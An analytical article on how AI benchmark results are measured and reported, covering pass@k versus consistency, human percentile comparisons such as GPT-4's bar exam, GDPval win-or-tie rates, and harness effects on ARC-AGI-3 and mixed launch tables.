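| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.73 |

An airline might reasonably prefer Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro because its results vary less, even though its accuracy is 1.3 points lower. But a high consistency score doesn't by itself make a model good, since a model that failed every task every time would score 1 for consistency. Gemini 2.5 Flash may score higher than 2.5 Pro on consistency partly because it fails more tasks on every attempt.

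Faults in a test can also make a model look inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% for accuracy and 0.48 for consistency on the original version of the airline test, and 71.8% and 0.66 on the cleaned-up version. If the cleanup accounts for the difference, some of the model's apparent unreliability came from faulty tasks.

### When one success is enough

Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds makes sense when every attempt is easy to check and the failures do no harm. Mathematical proofs written in a formal language come closest to meeting these conditions. A proof-checking program such as Lean can reject 99 faulty proofs and accept the hundredth, so a mathematician with enough computing power has little reason to care how often the model fails.

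Software tests are less dependable checkers. If one attempt in 100 is correct and the tests wrongly accept 1% of incorrect programs, about half of the programs that pass will be wrong. Making more attempts raises the chance that at least one program is correct, but it also produces more incorrect programs that pass.

Attempts also cost money. The SRE-Bench runs without spending limits took 16,768 attempts across five models, and Spence and colleagues put the total cost at roughly $566,000. That is about $34 per attempt, or $135 for four attempts at one file, not including the cost of finding out which of them is right.

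Risk evaluators have another reason to count any success, since an attacker may need to succeed only once. One of AISI's tests is a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The blog post *How good is Mythos?* explains that this meant completing all 32 steps "in at least one of the 10 attempts".

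The full count of successes is more informative than "at least one of ten", which could describe models with very different success rates. A model that succeeded 7% of the time would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and one that succeeded 60% of the time would be almost certain to. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

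Being first to finish is also weaker evidence of a leap than it sounds. The previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps and never finished, but *How good is Mythos?* notes that its best attempt reached step 28. If two models were equally likely to finish, and they finished three times between them in 20 attempts, all three successes would come from the same model about one time in five. The difference in average steps is better evidence that Mythos Preview was stronger, because it also reflects partial progress.

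A month later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second one, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the original simulation in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview's rise from three successes to six suggests improvement but doesn't establish it, since two equally capable models would show a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on the second simulation also suggests improvement, because the earlier version had failed there.

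Even for attackers, success rates over several attempts can exaggerate the danger when the test doesn't penalize failures. AISI's simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Under those conditions, a model with a 30% chance of success per attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If each failure had a 50% chance of locking the attacker out permanently, the overall chance of success would be at most about 46%, however many attempts the attacker planned. AISI rightly concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it network access. AISI can't tell from these tests how the model would perform against well-defended systems.

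### Matching the score to the decision

Each way of counting suits a different decision, and each needs some further information beside it.

| What the reader wants to know | Score to use | What else to publish |
|---|---|---|
| How often a single request will succeed | Average over single attempts | Number of runs and margin of error |
| Whether a job will succeed every time it runs | pass^k | The value of k |
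| Whether a correct result will turn up if someone checks every attempt | pass@k | The value of k, the method of checking and the cost |
| How well a product performs if it picks one of several answers itself | Best-of-k or majority voting | The value of k and the selector |
| Whether an attacker could succeed at least once | pass@k | Successes out of all attempts, and what a failure would cost the attacker |

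Testers could serve most of these readers at once by publishing how many tasks a model solved in none of its attempts, in one, in two, and so on. For four attempts, this takes five numbers per model. Anyone could then calculate the average, pass@4 and pass^4, and Sol's entry for "all four" would be a single figure instead of a range from 18% to 52%.

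## Ranking models against people

Few readers can tell whether a model's test score is good, so developers like to compare models with people. They often use percentile rank, which is the share of a stated group who scored below the model. A model at the 90th percentile outscored 90% of the group.

A model's rank depends on which people it is compared with. Similarly, someone who runs 10 kilometres in 50 minutes might beat 70% of the field in a charity run and come last in a national championship.

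Equal gains in percentile also don't mean equal gains in ability. Test scores usually follow a bell curve, with most people near the middle, so a small gain there moves a model past many people. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) estimated percentiles among people taking the main US bar exam for the first time. Improving from 280 to 290 points out of 400 moves a candidate from the 41st percentile to the 53rd, but improving from 350 to 360 moves a candidate only from the 96th to the 98th.

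Ranks are less informative when many people share the top mark. GPT-4 got 5 out of 5 on Advanced Placement Biology, an exam for American school students. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots this score at the 85th percentile, because 15% of candidates get a 5.

### GPT-4's score on the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test US lawyers take to qualify, with a score in the top 10% of test takers. The technical report gave GPT-4's score as 298 out of 400, roughly the 90th percentile, and GPT-3.5's as 213, roughly the 10th.

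Half the points on the Uniform Bar Exam come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half from six essays and two practical writing exercises. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a simulated exam and awarded it 157 points for the multiple-choice questions, 84 for the essays and 56 for the practical exercises. The total of 297 was one point below OpenAI's figure.

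OpenAI's report cites no source for the percentile. Martínez found a likely one in a footnote to an early draft by Katz and colleagues, who had looked up the score on a chart from the February 2019 Illinois exam. The chart put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

Many people who fail the bar exam in July retake it in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. Repeaters do much worse. In Illinois in February 2023, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-time candidates. Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile against February candidates and three other groups.

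| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July row comes from another Illinois chart. Nobody publishes the spread of scores among first-time candidates, so Martínez assumed a bell curve around their average of 287.6 points and worked out its width from the pass rate in New York. On that curve, 62% of first-time candidates score below GPT-4, and about 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. Among the 69% who pass, GPT-4 therefore outscores (62 − 31) ÷ 69, or 45%. Martínez's abstract gives 48%, but his table lists that figure for a score of 300.

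The 15th percentile for written work is less certain. Martínez calculated it by leaving out everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, although some of these people pass because they do well on the multiple-choice questions. If scores on the two halves were correlated at 0.7, for example, GPT-4's written work would rank near the 20th percentile of those who passed. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* wrongly gave the 15th percentile as GPT-4's rank among first-time candidates, where Martínez had put it at the 42nd.

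The percentile gain also depends on the comparison group. GPT-4 scored 85 points more than GPT-3.5, which was a rise of 80 percentile points by OpenAI's figures, but 60 among first-time candidates and 45 among those who passed. "10th to 90th" understates the rise on the February chart, where Martínez puts GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile.

### Doubts about the grading

Martínez reran the multiple-choice questions and got an accuracy of 75.6%, almost exactly the 75.7% that Katz and colleagues had reported. He had more doubts about the written half. Official graders use a detailed marking guide, receive training, and practise on 30 sample essays until their marks agree. Katz and colleagues had no such guide. Two of them, a law professor and a practising attorney, compared GPT-4's answers with good answers that Maryland publishes without scores, and they knew which answers were GPT-4's.

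Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official process. They reply that they debated each mark and tried to be strict, and that other lawyers who saw samples gave the same or higher marks. They add that GPT-4 would probably have passed in at least some states even with a much lower written score. Its overall score of 297 supports this claim, since it is 27 points above the usual pass mark.

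GPT-4's percentile is less robust than its passing result. Martínez calculates that if GPT-4 deserved nine points fewer for its written work, it would fall from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time candidates on the written half. Its overall score would then be 289, which still passes comfortably. The percentile also depends on the prompt. On the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 would rank at the 64th percentile of first-time candidates with a bare request and at the 87th with detailed instructions and worked examples.

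Katz and Bommarito also defended the 90th percentile figure. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) reports that they called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither reason addresses the objection that most February candidates have already failed once.

Even the scores of the fairest comparison group may understate what people can do. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) reports Martínez's comparison of the bar exam to a military fitness test that requires a seven-minute mile. A recruit who only has to meet that time may not train to run faster. Bar candidates likewise gain little from points above the pass mark, so their scores partly reflect how hard they chose to study.

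"GPT-4 passed" is therefore the stronger claim. It refers to a fixed standard that states use to license lawyers, and it remains true under every plausible correction to the grading. But passing doesn't show that GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job, most of which is unlike answering multiple-choice questions.

### Contest ratings and medals

Programming contests seem to avoid the problem of unmotivated opponents, because people enter them to win. Codeforces, a website that hosts such contests, gives entrants a rating similar to Elo. A rating's percentile is the share of accounts with lower ratings, so it depends on which accounts one includes.

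The ranking of DeepMind's AlphaCode, an early program-writing system, depended heavily on which people it was compared with. In 2022, DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode would rank on average within the top 54.3% of participants in ten recent Codeforces contests. It also estimated AlphaCode's rating at 1238, which was in the top 28% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. One likely reason for the gap is that regular competitors are counted in every contest they enter, while a list of users counts each person once, including beginners who tried a single contest.

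Counting inactive accounts can raise a model's percentile further. Suppose a site has 20,000 active users and 80,000 inactive ones, many of whom gave up as beginners. A model that outranks 15,000 of the active users is at the 75th percentile of active users. If it also outranks 70,000 of the inactive ones, it is at the 85th percentile of all accounts.

A model's percentile rank in a hacking contest depends on whether teams that registered but solved nothing are counted. If 1,000 teams register, 400 solve at least one problem, and a model outscores all but 40 teams, it has beaten 96% of the registered teams but only 90% of those that solved something. A developer that wants a high rank will prefer to count every registered team.

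The best systems have since reached the top of some contests. At the 2025 finals of the ICPC, the leading university programming contest, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. Once a system has beaten everyone, a percentile can't show how far ahead it is, and once it has solved every problem, the contest's score can't measure further improvement.

In July 2026, AFP reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced that their systems scored 100% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. The systems are therefore at the 98.9th percentile by the strict definition, because 659 people scored below them.

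That group was extremely strong. Each country sends at most six school students, usually after several rounds of national competition, so the top 1% of contestants are far rarer than the top 1% of students. But the rules exclude university students and professional mathematicians, so the result does not rank the systems against mathematicians in general. A tie at 100% also does not show whether the systems or the seven students would do better on harder problems.

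### Doctors without their usual tools

People and models often work under different conditions. In June 2025 Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system correctly diagnosed 85.5% of a set of difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A group of 21 practising doctors from the United States and Britain averaged 20%. Both could ask questions and order tests before settling on a diagnosis, but the doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or AI tools.

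The restriction makes sense if the aim is to measure what doctors can work out alone. But it makes the comparison much less useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the system, because the hospital's doctors look things up and refer puzzling patients to specialists. Journals also choose such cases for their difficulty, so the doctors' 20% is a poor guide to their accuracy with ordinary patients. A more useful experiment would compare doctors using their normal resources with doctors who also have the system.

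Researchers at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and other organisations published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Its 322 questions are about solving practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. Experts averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialties, although they could search the internet. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts within their specialties.

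The rank is impressive, but o3 answered only 43.8% of the questions correctly, while "better than 94% of expert virologists" could suggest that it was nearly always right. Both o3 and the experts scored low partly because an answer earned credit only if it identified every correct statement in a list. The questions were also chosen to be hard to answer by searching, which puts people who rely on the internet at a disadvantage against a model that has absorbed much of the literature. And the test measures written advice, whereas virologists also need practical skill at the bench. Developers have used virology results in deciding which safeguards a model needs, and for that purpose the score is as important as the rank.

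### "Wins or ties" on GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares finished work instead of exam scores. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, describes how professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. For the 220 tasks OpenAI made public, other professionals in each field saw the request with two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human expert, and judged which was better. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

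The usual headline figure is the share of comparisons in which the model's work won or tied. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4, up from 70.9% for GPT-5.2. A ZDNET headline, listed as a source in Best Practice AI's *Expert Q&A*, said the model "clobbers humans on pro-level work in tests - by 83%".

The 83% is the share of comparisons in which the model won or tied, not its margin of victory. Graders preferred the human's work in the other 17%. The text of OpenAI's announcement gives only the combined rate, without separating wins from ties, and that rate fits all three of these invented results.

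| Model preferred | Tie | Human preferred | Model wins or ties | Human wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 0% | 17% | 83% | 17% |
| 53% | 30% | 17% | 83% | 47% |
| 20% | 63% | 17% | 83% | 80% |

The model is far ahead of the human in the top row and almost level in the bottom row. Counting ties in the model's favor also means that a score of 50% doesn't indicate equal performance. If 30% of comparisons are ties and the rest split evenly, the model and the human each win or tie 65% of the time.

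The same confusion affected coverage of the first GDPval results, from September 2025. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, was as good as or better than the experts' in 47.6% of comparisons, so graders preferred the human's work in the other 52.4%. The article's text fairly described models as "approaching parity", but its headline overstated the result.

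A win does not show how much better the work was. A slightly neater spreadsheet counts the same as one that avoids a disastrous mistake, so a model could win most comparisons and still be the riskier choice.

Disagreement among graders can make a large lead look smaller. Patwardhan and colleagues found that human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume every grader picks the better piece of work with the same probability, that probability is about 82%, since 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.71. A model whose work was better every time would then win only about 82% of comparisons. Graders could also sometimes guess which work came from a model, because Grok's output, for example, occasionally included its name.

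GDPval's tasks come with complete instructions and allow no follow-up questions, although finding out what a client wants is often part of the job. The Next Web's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sets new records on professional benchmarks* (2026) described the 83% figure correctly and presented it alongside APEX-Agents, a test of longer professional tasks. In January 2026, the best models completed fewer than 25% of those tasks on the first attempt, so a model that matches professionals on most well-defined tasks may still fail most long ones.

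### The median player in ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize builds a human baseline into every ARC-AGI-3 score. The baseline is the median number of actions taken by people who finished a level. Like the models, these people play without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, explains that when an even number of people finish, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts.

A model's score on a level is the baseline number of actions divided by the number the model took, with the result squared. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight, so a model that finishes only the first four levels of a five-level game can score at most 66.7%, according to ARC Prize.

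The choice of human baseline has a large effect on ARC-AGI-3 scores because the formula squares the ratio of the baseline's action count to the model's. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was changed to the median player because a single lucky choice could produce an unusually short run. If the second-best player took 20 actions and the median player took 40, a model that took 40 would have scored 25% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. Together with a higher cap on level scores, the change raised results by only about half a percentage point. ARC Prize called this marginal, though leading models were scoring below 1% at the time.

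ARC Prize also describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people beat each game. This is easy to mistake for an average score. By ARC Prize's counts, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, or 42%. Only 2 of 14 players beat the hardest one. People tried about nine games in each 90-minute session, or one every ten minutes, so some who failed might have succeeded with more time.

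The same mistake is easy to make with the earlier ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the benchmark's 100% human baseline meant at least two people had solved at least part of each task. The post's author knew of nobody who had scored 100% on the 120 tasks used for the published AI scores.

*momom2's Shortform* is harsher, calling the contrast between "100%" for people and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get the result it wanted. The charge of bad faith goes too far, because ARC Prize published its method and the players' moves. But ARC Prize did compare a reference point for people with an actual score for models. Many of the people tested would have scored well below 100% under the same formula, because they left games unfinished or took more actions than the baseline.

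The baseline now makes models look less impressive than they are, because it leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level. On the last level of the hardest public game, it is based on the only two of 14 players who finished, so a model that matches it has done better than most of the people tested. When GPT-6 Astra ran in a harness with OpenAI's own features, it used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize summarised this as beating "the median tested human", which understates the result.

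Counting actions also favours models because it counts moves in the game but not the reasoning between them, however long. The result shows that Astra needed less experience of the games than successful human players did, but not that it needed less thought, time or money.

### What a human baseline should report

Despite these problems, human results give readers a familiar point of comparison. Few people can interpret a score of 43.8% on a virology test, but most learn something from hearing that experts averaged 22.1%. Human results also help show whether a test is hard or faulty. If specialists with plenty of time fail most of the questions, the test may be very difficult or its answer key may be wrong, and someone should check which.

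Published human baselines often omit details readers need to judge them. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 included a human baseline. Of those, just one stated how long people had to answer, and one other gave the screen resolution, which matters when the task is to spot a small detail.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, says developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI test. If developers summarise the human results differently from the model's, for instance by comparing the model's average with the best person's score, they should explain why. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or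 impractical, and give readers something else to compare the score with.

A companion paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found "noticeable differences". It suggested that developers could make easy improvements by copying one another's best practices.

The standard would have caught several of the problems above. Microsoft would meet it on the doctors' resources, because it disclosed the restriction. OpenAI's bar exam claim would fail, because OpenAI called the comparison group "test takers" without disclosing that most of them were repeating the exam. Requiring the full distribution of human scores would also help, because readers could then calculate a model's rank against the group that interests them. ARC Prize has released 342 step-by-step records of people playing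 its public games, so anyone can calculate the players' 42% success rate. The organisation that writes the Uniform Bar Exam does not publish the exam's score distribution, so GPT-4's rank among first-time candidates can only be estimated.

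## Scores obtained under different settings

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about how to test models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with one harness and almost 100% with another. OpenAI announced the higher score next to an older model's score from the less favourable harness, and news outlets repeated the comparison.

### From 7.8% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3

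Anyone can play ARC Prize's 25 public games. ARC Prize uses a separate, semi-private set for official scores and shows those games only to companies that agree not to store them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month.

Sol's result puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and completed the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's staff reviewed Sol's attempts and blamed two features of the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so Sol could no longer see its early moves.

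OpenAI then ran Sol in its own harness, with two settings it uses in its products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises old context instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

In September, ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games in two harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the minimal standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which let it keep its reasoning and use compaction.

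OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra listed 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5 in one row. In a footnote, OpenAI said it had run Astra in its own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance". It did not say that the other two scores came from the standard harness. This is hard to defend, because OpenAI had argued in July that the standard harness badly understated what Sol could do, yet in September it used Sol's score from that harness as the baseline for Astra's improvement.

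### How much of the gap came from the harness

Astra's 99.9% is 92.1 points higher than Sol's 7.8%. One way to divide the gap is to change the model first, then the harness. Replacing Sol with Astra in the standard harness raises the score by 54.9 points, to 62.7%, assuming ARC Prize did not alter that harness between July and September. Moving Astra to the adapter harness adds the other 37.2 points.

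Changing the harness first gives a different split, but calculating it requires a score for Sol in the adapter harness, and ARC Prize lists none. Hacker News commenter intenex quoted OpenAI as estimating that Sol would score "in the ballpark of ~30%" there. OpenAI's footnote on the ARC-AGI-3 result contains no such estimate. OpenAI edited the announcement several times after launch, so the wording may come from another version, but the quote is unconfirmed.

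The estimate is at least plausible. On the public games, the new settings raised Sol's score by 25 points, to 2.9 times what it had been. Adding 25 points to 7.8% gives 32.8%, and multiplying 7.8% by 2.9 gives about 22.5%. The table uses both figures.

| Order of the changes | Points from the harness | Points from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 37.2 | 54.9 |
| Harness first, if Sol would score 32.8% | 25.0 | 67.1 |
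| Harness first, if Sol would score 22.5% | 14.7 | 77.4 |

On these figures, the model accounts for between 60% and 84% of the gap. The Next Web's headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore overstates the harness's role. The article itself is more measured. It calls the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% "an enormous jump" and says that The Next Web's own launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness.

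The size of the harness effect also depends on reasoning effort, the setting for how much computation the model uses before it answers. ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort levels.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
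| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

Astra's two headline scores came from different effort levels, max in the standard harness and high in the adapter. At low effort, changing only the harness raised Astra's score from 17.5% to 98.0%. Each figure is from a single run, so chance may explain some of the irregularities, such as Astra scoring higher in the standard harness at no effort than at low effort. But chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of at least 36 points between the harnesses at every level.

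ARC-AGI-3 also gives a model a higher score for using fewer moves, so the extra 37 points could come from finishing more levels, finishing them in fewer moves, or both.

### Public and semi-private games

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is doubtful because Sol's score came from the public games in OpenAI's harness, while Opus 5's came from the semi-private games in the official harness.

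It is unclear which model the difference in games favours. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, the public games are harder, so a model should do better on the semi-private set. But in the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and only 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The rough estimates for Sol on the semi-private games with the new settings are 22.5% and 32.8%, one below and one above Opus 5's 30.2%. Opus 5 might also gain from a harness suited to it, so the published scores don't establish that Sol beat it.

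Other developers soon reported near-perfect scores for Opus 5. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run with the group's own software and contrasts the result with the model's "current 30.16% score". The 99.95% is self-reported and covers 25 games, the same number as in the public set. ARC Prize measured the 30.16% on the semi-private games. Strands Agents also let Opus 5 search a log of its moves and write and run programs, and the model wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games.

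The result is good evidence that Opus 5 can master such games when it has a computer to work with, but the tools and probably the games changed along with the harness, so it is weak evidence that a better harness alone would raise the official score from 30% to almost 100%. ARC Prize tested Astra with a similar set-up, called PRO-LONG, in a side experiment and described the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

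### The arguments for each harness

OpenAI has a strong case here for testing with product settings, because it trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning. Deleting that reasoning after every move is closer to removing part of the system than to testing it without help. Both settings were general features that any developer could switch on, not ones OpenAI had designed for ARC-AGI-3.

ARC Prize wanted to measure a model's own ability to learn, but a harness can contain a lot of human problem-solving. The Decoder reports a test by ARC Prize and Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness built by hand for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The people who built the harness had in effect solved the first game themselves. ARC Prize also believes a truly general AI should be able to decide for itself what to write down, and so should not need special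 memory features.

The Duke result is a strong argument against harnesses built for particular games, but it doesn't apply to OpenAI's two settings, which contain no information about the games. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted this distinction in his reply to OpenAI, which The Decoder added to its article. He still ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or with knowledge of its format. He considered general settings available to all customers acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", even though different companies' settings create "a potential parity issue".

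By that standard, the adapter harness is fair, but the Strands Agents run probably isn't. The run's published code gives the model instructions for writing ARC-AGI-3 moves and keeps the current board in a file for it, which counts as knowledge of the format.

The standard harness may not have been neutral. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize accessed OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If so, Opus 5's lead over Sol in July came partly from the difference in interfaces, although both models had officially run under the same conditions.

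The cost figures support OpenAI's side. The adapter was cheaper than the standard harness at every effort level, even though its scores were higher. At max, a run cost $17,332 with the adapter and $26,098 in the standard harness. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

ARC Prize now publishes both results, but the single ARC-AGI-3 column on its *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, GPT-6 at 99.95% and November's GPT-6.2 at 100%. Anyone who plots that column as a trend will count the effect of changing the harness as progress in the models.

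### Launch tables assembled from several sources

The ARC-AGI-3 row mixed two harnesses on one benchmark. Whole launch tables have a similar problem because companies seldom run every rival model themselves. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models in the first days of September 2026, each with a comparison table. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, traced where many of the numbers came from.

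Marie reports that Google again used other developers' own scores by default. It took its rivals' results on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, from a public leaderboard run by the company Datacurve. It copied Opus 5's score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, from Anthropic's announcement. Meta tested its own models and chose rivals' scores from tests it ran itself, official leaderboards and developers' disclosures. Like Google, it used Datacurve's leaderboard for DeepSWE.

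Earlier documents describe the same practice. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) combines Google's own runs with results from several outside leaderboards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* reports rival models' results at the highest reasoning setting by default, or the best available result if there is none at that setting. This is a reasonable way to fill a gap, but it can mean that a rival's score comes from a weaker setting.

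In *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, written for the first model in that series, Meta reported "the most favorable result" when it had both a rival's published score and a score it had measured itself. Choosing the higher of two uncertain scores slightly overstates the rival's performance, which makes any lead Meta claims more credible. For coding and agent benchmarks, Meta used developers' own scores by default.

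As Marie points out, copying a competitor's published score can be fairer than rerunning its model in unfamiliar software. The risk is that a company spends weeks finding the best settings for its new model, then compares the result with a rival's older score from a less careful run.

### Small differences on DeepSWE

The September tables listed these scores on DeepSWE. Google's figures come from Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*, which reproduces Google's table, and Meta's come from its own *Muse Spark 1.3* page.

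| Model | Google's table | Meta's table | OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | — | 75.4% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | — | — | 74.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | — | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 73.0% | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | — | — | 67.4% |

Opus 5 is ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's table and behind it in OpenAI's. The discrepancies are tiny and may have trivial causes. For instance, rounding OpenAI's 72.7% and 73.7% to whole numbers gives Meta's 73.0% and 74.0%. But the models' scores are so close that even rounding can change their order.

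A reader who combined the tables would conclude that Muse Spark 1.3 leads Astra by 1.3 points. If the two results are treated as independent, a lead of that size would exceed its 95% margin of error only on a test with more than 8,000 tasks. Testing both models on the same tasks would lower the number of tasks needed, but Meta and OpenAI ran their models separately, in different software.

The 67.4% for Fable 5.1 is harder to explain, because OpenAI's table gives its predecessor, Fable 5, a higher score of 69.9%. Marie found that the 67.4% matches Anthropic's report on Fable 5.1. If Fable 5's score came from another source, the apparent decline could come from a change of tester. The decline could also be real, since a new model can be worse than the old one at some tasks.

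### A score that nearly doubled on AutomationBench

The discrepancies are far larger on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows from start to finish. Marie reports the figures in Anthropic's column.

| Model | Anthropic's table | OpenAI's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | — | 41.4% | — |
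| Muse Spark 1.3 | — | — | 49.6% |

Subtracting Astra's 41.4% in OpenAI's table from Muse Spark's 49.6% in Meta's is meaningless. Opus 5 appears in both tables, and Muse Spark scored 0.7 points less than it, while Astra scored 14.5 points more. Astra therefore looks stronger when both are compared with Opus 5, despite its lower score. This does not prove that Astra is stronger, because the two tests may have differed in difficulty or in what they rewarded.

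Opus 5 leads Sol by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table, 8.8 in OpenAI's and only 3.6 in Meta's. Whatever Meta did differently helped Sol more than it helped Opus 5, so subtracting a constant from Meta's scores wouldn't fix the comparison.

Marie suggests that the scores may differ because of the benchmark version, harness, tools, budget or scoring rule. The methodology Marie describes allows Meta to take scores from its own tests, a leaderboard or a developer's disclosure. Meta's 50.3% matches neither Anthropic's figure nor OpenAI's, so it probably came from a leaderboard or Meta's own tests.

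The scoring rule alone can change a model's score by more than 30 points. Meta reports OSWorld 2.0 scores both with partial credit for unfinished tasks and with credit only for completed ones. Opus 5 scores 68.3% with partial credit and 31.4% without it. It leads Muse Spark 1.3 by 1.4 points when partial credit is given but trails it by 0.6 points otherwise.

Marie found an OSWorld score of 75.4% for Opus 5 in Anthropic's and Google's tables, but OpenAI's table gives 70.2%. OpenAI explains the discrepancy in a careful footnote. It used only the tasks that work without internet access, and it used the official settings, whereas Anthropic had modified some tasks and their grading. Astra scored 72.6%, so it ranks above Opus 5 if readers use OpenAI's figure and below it if they use Anthropic's.

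Blank cells can mislead too. OpenAI's table includes the Coding Agent Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 67.0 for Astra, 67.2 for Fable 5, 68.1 for Opus 5 and a dash for Fable 5.1. The Next Web reports that Fable 5.1 led that index with 70. The result may have appeared too late for the launch, but readers of the table would not know that the missing score was higher than the other three.

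### How far software and providers move a score

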